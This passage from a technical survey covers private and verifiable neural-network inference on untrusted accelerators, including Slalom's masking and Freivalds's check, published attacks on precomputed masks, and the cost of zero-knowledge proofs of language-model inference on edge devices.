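| System | Conditions | Time per token, 7–13 billion weights | Projected time, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Trusted dealer, preparation not included | 23–38 seconds | 115 seconds |
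| PUMA | Three computers | 164 seconds | 27 minutes |
| BumbleBee | Two computers, no dealer | 832 seconds | 2.3 hours |
| NEXUS, one request | Encryption only | 28 minutes | 4 hours |
| NEXUS, 32 requests at once | Encryption only | 52 seconds | 7.6 minutes |

The fastest systems in the table rely on a dealer or a third computer, or process many requests together. SIGMA's dealer would have to send about 1.4 TB of prepared data for each request to the larger model, which would take about 20 minutes even at 9.4 gigabits per second. The figures also come from different processors and prompt lengths. BumbleBee's time is 832 seconds, for example, but Lu and colleagues measured 478 seconds with a very short prompt. Newer encrypted systems are faster than NEXUS, and Yu and colleagues' estimate of five to seven minutes per token for Llama 3 8B is shorter than both BumbleBee times.

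The connection probably matters more to an edge device than these differences do. A battery-powered sensor on a mobile network could hardly exchange several gigabytes for each answer, so full encryption suits it better if it can wait for the result. Two accelerators on the same board have a fast connection with almost no delay, which removes much of the overhead of sharing. EncFormer and BumbleBee were both designed for a user and a distant server, so their timings do not show how fast two such accelerators would be.

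## Checking and masking work sent to an untrusted accelerator

An owner with only one accelerator cannot split private data between chips, but can pair the accelerator with a small trusted processor. The trusted processor masks the numbers, sends the network's heavy arithmetic to the accelerator and checks the answers. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) is the best-known system of this kind. It used an Intel SGX enclave as the trusted processor and a GPU in the same computer as the accelerator. The method works with any trusted processor, so an owner who doubts enclaves after TEE.fail could use a separate simple chip.

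Nearly all the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying inputs by weights. In VGG16, a large image-recognition network, everything else makes up about 1.5% of the computation. Slalom uses the fact that checking a matrix multiplication takes much less computation than doing one.

### Freivalds's check

Rusins Freivalds published the check in 1977. Suppose the accelerator returns a matrix *C* and claims that it equals *AB*. The trusted processor picks a random vector *r* and tests whether

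*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With *r* = (1, 2), and working modulo 97, both sides equal (63, 46). If the accelerator returns 51 instead of 50, the right side becomes (63, 48) and the processor rejects the answer.

This error would get through only if the second number in *r* were 0, which happens once in 97 times. In general, a wrong product passes only if one of the random numbers happens to take the single value that cancels the error. If the processor chooses each number from |*S*| possible values and repeats the check *k* times, the chance of missing an error is at most

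(1/|*S*|)ᵏ.

Slalom chooses from about a million values and checks twice, so its chance of accepting a wrong result for a 50-layer network is less than 1 in 22 billion.

Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices in the ordinary way takes *n*³ multiplications, while one check takes 3*n*². For *n* = 2,048, that is 8.6 billion against 12.6 million. But inside the enclave, checking was only four to eight times as fast as multiplying, probably because the check has to read three large matrices and does little arithmetic on each number. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) timed a simple version of the check, with ten repetitions, on three types of chip. This version took 2 to 29 times as long as the multiplication for small matrices, but only 3–12% as long when *n* was at least 16,384. Running the repetitions together made it faster.

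Edge devices often process one input at a time, so the accelerator multiplies a weight matrix *W* by a single vector *x*. Freivalds's check then saves no work, because multiplying *r* by *W* takes as much work as multiplying *W* by *x*. Tramèr and Boneh avoided this by multiplying *r* by *W* in advance, since the weights stay the same for every input. Each check then needs only one multiplication for every number that goes into or comes out of the layer. The enclave also no longer needs to store the weights, which cuts the memory it needs for VGG16 from 550 MB to 36 MB.

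The accelerator must not learn *r*, or it could choose an error that cancels out in the check. The key used to make the tags on secret shares must stay hidden for the same reason. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reused *r* gradually leaks, because the accelerator can submit wrong answers and see which ones the processor accepts. The processor can limit the leak by stopping at the first failure and preparing a new *r*.

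Freivalds's check would detect the Trojan by Warnecke and colleagues, which swaps weights inside the accelerator. It would miss a backdoor in the network's own weights, because the accelerator would multiply those weights correctly. When a check fails, the trusted processor still doesn't have the right answer, so it has to redo the work itself or stop.

### Hiding the input behind a mask

Slalom hides an input by adding a random mask to it. For example, suppose a layer has the weights (3, 5) and the input (2, 4), again modulo 97. The trusted processor picks the mask (10, 20) and calculates its effect in advance: 3 × 10 + 5 × 20 = 130, which is 33 modulo 97. When the input arrives, the processor adds the mask and sends (12, 24). The accelerator returns 3 × 12 + 5 × 24 = 156, which is 59 modulo 97. The processor subtracts 33 and gets the correct answer, 26.

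The pair (12, 24), like a single share of a secret, reveals nothing about the input. Masking requires whole numbers in a fixed range, so Slalom rounds the weights and inputs and works modulo a prime of about 16.8 million. The rounding lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point on the networks tested.

Like a triple, a mask is safe to use only once. If the next input is (5, 4) and the processor reuses the mask, the accelerator receives (15, 24). Subtracting the first pair it received gives (3, 0), which reveals that the first number rose by 3 and the second did not change. With two pictures from a fixed camera, the difference would show what had moved. If the accelerator could guess one whole input, such as a black picture at night, it could calculate the mask and recover every other input that used it.

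Working out a mask's effect takes as many multiplications as the layer itself, and the accelerator can't do this work because that would reveal the mask. Over a whole day, a device using Slalom can therefore process no more private inputs than its trusted processor could alone. But the device can prepare masks while idle and then answer quickly when data arrive. Tramèr and Boneh recommend the method for data that come at irregular intervals.

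### Slalom's speed in 2018

The table shows Slalom's speedup over the enclave alone, measured in images processed per second. MobileNet is a small network designed for phones, and the fused version leaves out some of its nonlinear functions.

| Network | Checked | Checked and masked |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 20.3 | 10.7 |
| MobileNet | 3.6 | not given |
| MobileNet, fused | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| ResNet, five sizes | 6.6–14.4 | 4.4–9.0 |

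The last column excludes the time to prepare the masks, and its ResNet figures come from a preliminary program that did not use correct mask effects. With no protection, the GPU was more than 50 times as fast as the enclave.

The GPU accounted for at most 10% of Slalom's running time, so even an infinitely fast accelerator would have saved at most 10%. The trusted processor used the rest to add and remove masks, check results and compute the nonlinear functions. It has to compute these functions itself because it could not remove the mask from their output. Multiplying a masked input by the weights gives the true result plus a known amount, which the processor can subtract, but a function that replaces negative numbers with zero does not keep the two parts separate. MobileNet gained least because it does little arithmetic on each number, which leaves less work to hand to the GPU.

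### Attacks on masks from a small fixed set

Preparing a new mask for every input is slow, so some designers prepare a few masks and their effects in advance, then mix them in random proportions for each input. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, measured the time this saves with Llama 3 8B. Calculating fresh masks on demand delayed the first word of an answer by 187 seconds, while mixing ten stored masks cut the delay to 3.61 seconds.

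But the mixtures are not random enough to hide the input completely. Suppose every mask is a multiple of (10, 20). If the processor hides the input (5, 4) by adding three times (10, 20), the accelerator receives (35, 64). Doubling the first number and subtracting the second gives 6 for both the masked input and the true one, because the second number in every mask is twice the first. An attacker who controls the accelerator can therefore learn a fact about the input without knowing which multiple the processor used. With ten stored masks and inputs of 14,336 numbers, an attacker who has collected about a dozen masked copies of a known input can derive 14,326 such facts from each masked input.

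Saini and colleagues used this against TransLinkGuard, a system that hides a company's model from the device's owner by scrambling the order of the weights. They recovered the scrambling of one layer of Llama 3 8B in about 6 minutes, and of a model with 405 billion weights in about 100 minutes. Storing more masks only delayed the attack. However, they attacked a simulation with ten stored masks, arguing that designers would have to use stored masks to keep the system fast. Slalom is not vulnerable because it uses each mask only once.

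The same flaw defeated the checks in two other systems, Soter and TSQP. Both check only the results for test inputs, which are slipped in among the real ones and whose answers the enclave already knows. The enclave makes each test by mixing ten stored tests, so the attacker can learn to recognise the tests, answer them correctly and falsify everything else. Freivalds's check covers every result, so the accelerator has no tests to recognise.

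*Slalom at the Carnival* is a 2024 scheme for making masks from public information with little computation, but Merbaum and colleagues showed that one version can leak information about the input. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) broke ArrowCloak, which disguises weights, by exploiting mathematical structure that remained in the disguised weights.

Merbaum and colleagues also propose a mask that takes little computation. The processor adds up a few randomly chosen columns from a very large public table and looks up the effect of each column in a second table. The first table has more columns than the mask has numbers, so an attacker can't cancel the masks as in the example. To remove a mask, an attacker would have to work out which columns the processor chose, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. With a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix, masking and checking took the trusted side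 7.27 milliseconds, while doing the multiplication itself would have taken 135.12 milliseconds. However, the tables take up more memory than the model.

### Language models

Slalom's division of labour suits language models less well than image networks, whose nonlinear functions are simple. A language model uses softmax to weigh every token against all the earlier ones. For a prompt of 6,000 tokens, each attention head produces 36 million numbers, which under Slalom's scheme have to travel from the accelerator to the enclave and back.

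*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) moves softmax to the GPU as well and has the enclave check it. In tests on models with 3 to 14 billion weights, this was 3.86 to 5.42 times as fast as Slalom's approach for answers of 10,000 tokens, and 2.21 to 3.15 times as fast as running the whole model in the enclave. Slalom's approach was therefore slower than not using the GPU at all. The system checks the GPU's results but does not hide the data from it.

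Data sent to the GPU needs masking because it can expose what users typed. In *SpliTEE*, Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) reconstructed prompts from unmasked numbers with almost 80% accuracy. They also adapted Slalom's masks to two models with 3 and 4 billion weights. None of 100 answers matched the original model's word for word, and only 20% of the tokens agreed. The answers were still close in meaning, and these comparisons exaggerate the difference because one changed word alters everything after it.

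They replaced the masks with ordinary random noise, which avoids the rounding. The resulting system was nearly twice as fast as the enclave alone but about eight times slower than an unprotected GPU. Adding enough noise for a strong guarantee also changed the answers. Their formal guarantee covers only one use of the GPU at a time, although a single answer involves thousands. Better rounding looks like the safer remedy, because Merbaum and colleagues kept Slalom's kind of arithmetic and worsened their models' predictions by at most 0.2%.

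Merbaum and colleagues also sped up the check. They use a vector *r* that is almost entirely zeros, so that multiplying it by the weights takes little work. By itself this would miss most errors, because a single wrong number would usually meet a zero. They therefore first apply an error-correcting code, which spreads any error over a fixed share *δ* of a longer list. If *r* then has *t* numbers that are not zero, the chance of missing all the errors is at most

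(1 − *δ*)ᵗ.

With *δ* = 20% and *t* = 100, this probability is about 2 in 10 billion. An error can also cancel out by chance, as in the ordinary check, so the test is repeated. The prepared data contain no secret, so one party can publish them for anyone to verify.

With this check, a laptop without a GPU used a remote server to run Llama 4, a model with 400 billion weights, at 7 to 15 tokens a second. The laptop verified every multiplication the server did and handled the rest of the computation itself. On the smaller Qwen3-32B, checking the server's work was 81 to 270 times as fast as running the model on the laptop or on a desktop. This comparison overstates the method's advantage because the model did not fit into either machine's memory. The server could read the prompts. The version that hides them requires an exchange of messages for each multiplication, and Merbaum and colleagues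 tested it with a data-centre GPU as the trusted processor.

An owner who trusts the accelerator's maker can use its confidential mode instead, with much less overhead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead of Nvidia's confidential mode at under 7% for a language model with 8 billion weights. But *Enabling Low-Cost Secure Computing on Untrusted In-Memory Architectures* (2025) notes that most accelerators lack the hardware for attestation, and that the owner would still have to rule out backdoors from the supply chain.

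### A slow chip that checks a fast one

Freivalds's check works only for matrix multiplication. Computer scientists have also developed proof systems for almost any computation, in which the party that does the work proves to another that the result is right, without the second party having to repeat the work. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) applies these systems to the problem of sabotaged chips. An advanced but untrusted foundry makes a fast chip that computes results and proves them correct, and a trusted foundry with old equipment makes a slow chip that checks the proofs.

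Zebra treats a computation as layers of additions and multiplications. The slow, trusted chip uses a random challenge to combine all the outputs into one number. The fast, untrusted chip's answer turns this into a claim about the layer before, and the chips repeat the process until the claim concerns only the original input, which the slow chip has. If the fast chip returns a wrong output, it has to keep giving false answers at each layer, and its final claim will almost certainly contradict the input.

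For *d* layers of *G* operations each, the slow chip's work grows with *d* × log *G* instead of *d* × *G*. With 20 layers of a million operations, that is 400 steps times a constant, instead of 20 million. The slow chip also has to read the input and output.

The fast chip has to produce the proof, which in earlier systems took at least 100,000 times as much work as the computation itself, and usually more than 10 million times. Wahby and colleagues reasoned that the gap between foundries could be even larger than this overhead. They cite India, whose own technology was 25 years behind and 100 million times worse, measured by chip area multiplied by energy use.

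Zebra beat a trusted chip working alone only if the two foundries were more than a decade apart in technology and the computation had tens of thousands of suitable operations. Even then it was only two to three times better. Comparisons, which neural networks use often, make the computation much larger. Zebra's trusted chip also needs fresh secret data for every run, so a trusted party has to deliver a hard drive of it from time to time. Slalom avoids most of these problems because its accelerator only has to multiply.

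### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a result is correct without revealing anything else. A company can use one to prove that an answer came from the model it advertised while keeping the weights secret. Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, give the example of a provider that secretly runs a smaller model to save money. The owner of an edge device usually has the weights already and needs only a proof that the result is correct.

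Ganji's 2025 talk, *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators*, described a design in which a secure processor requires such a proof from an AI processor. The team had not yet demonstrated the design.

Published proving times vary widely. *DiFR* (2025) cites a general-purpose system that took 2,646 seconds per token for Llama 2 7B, and zkLLM (2024), which took 803 seconds for the 13-billion-weight version. *Sable* (2026) gives zkLLM's proving time as 30.2 picoseconds per weight and token, which implies that the 803 seconds covered about 2,000 tokens together. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer after it was complete would take minutes. *DiFR* repeats an estimate of 18 days, which treats the 803 seconds as the time for one token.

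| System | Model and task | Hardware | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 7B, one run | not given | 388 seconds |
| zkLLM | Llama 2 13B, about 2,000 tokens | A100 GPU | 803 seconds |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 16-core processor | 21.8 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4, one token after a prompt of 1,024 | H100 GPU | 58.8 seconds |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5-32B, 1,000 tokens | One GPU | 15–24 seconds |

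The first row comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the last is calculated from *Sable*'s time of 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per weight and token. By that measure, *Sable* is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, partly because it ran on a faster GPU and does not keep the weights secret. FlashProve is Anthropic's system, and its times come from Merbaum and colleagues.

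Nonlinear functions also make proofs slow to generate. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a method for proving that a company trained a model as it claims, softmax took 56–64% of the proving time on models with more than a billion weights.

Checking a proof is faster than making one, but it can still take seconds. Checking took 2.36 seconds for zkLLM on the 7-billion-weight model and about 21 seconds for FlashProve. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports 10.1 milliseconds for a model with 0.6 billion weights, after 450 seconds of proving on a GPU. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also tests a lighter method that checks a random path through the network. The chip commits to all its intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, and the check takes 12.44 milliseconds. This method should catch a chip that runs a different model, but it could easily miss a Trojan that changes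 one number.

### Time and power on an edge device

An edge device could check many of these proofs, but its accelerator would also have to make them. FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one token of a very large model. On an H100 at full load, that would use roughly 6 to 11 watt-hours, or a third to three-quarters of a phone battery. Smaller models need less, but a proof for GPT-2 still took more than 20 seconds on a 16-core processor. Zero-knowledge proofs are too slow for a camera or a car, though they might suit a device that needs proofs for only a few important decisions a day.

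Freivalds's check is much closer to being practical. MobileNet needs about 570 million multiplications per image, while checking them twice with prepared vectors takes about 21 million. A microcontroller that does 100 million multiplications a second would need 5.7 seconds to run the network but only about 0.2 seconds to check it, plus the time for the nonlinear functions. It could check perhaps two or three images a second. Slalom's enclave alone ran MobileNet at 16 images a second, so a gain of 3.6 times would bring it to about 58, enough for video. But the enclave's processor drew 30 watts, far too much for a small battery.

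Memory is also limited. According to Saini and colleagues, TrustZone usually reserves 16 to 64 MB for protected programs, and *ShadowNet* (2020) found only 14 MB available on one development board. The prepared vectors for MobileNet take up about 22 MB if each number takes four bytes. The trusted processor also needs memory that the accelerator can't access. Otherwise, the accelerator could read *r* and the masks.

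An owner who mainly wants to find out whether a chip is sabotaged can save power by checking a random sample of its results. Suppose the device checks one image in ten, and the accelerator must commit to its results before it learns which images will be checked. A Trojan that falsifies the result for a single image has a 90% chance of going unnoticed. If it misreads a stop sign in 30 images in a row, the device has a 96% chance of catching it, but may do so too late to respond to that sign.

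The same saving isn't possible with masks, because every private image needs its own set. For MobileNet, the stored mask effects take up about 20 MB per image, or 1.7 TB for a day at one image a second. Preparing a set takes the microcontroller as long as analysing an image by itself, so it could prepare only about 15,000 sets a day. This makes masking useless for a security camera that records all day, but it might be enough for a doorbell that takes a few dozen pictures and has to recognise each visitor quickly.
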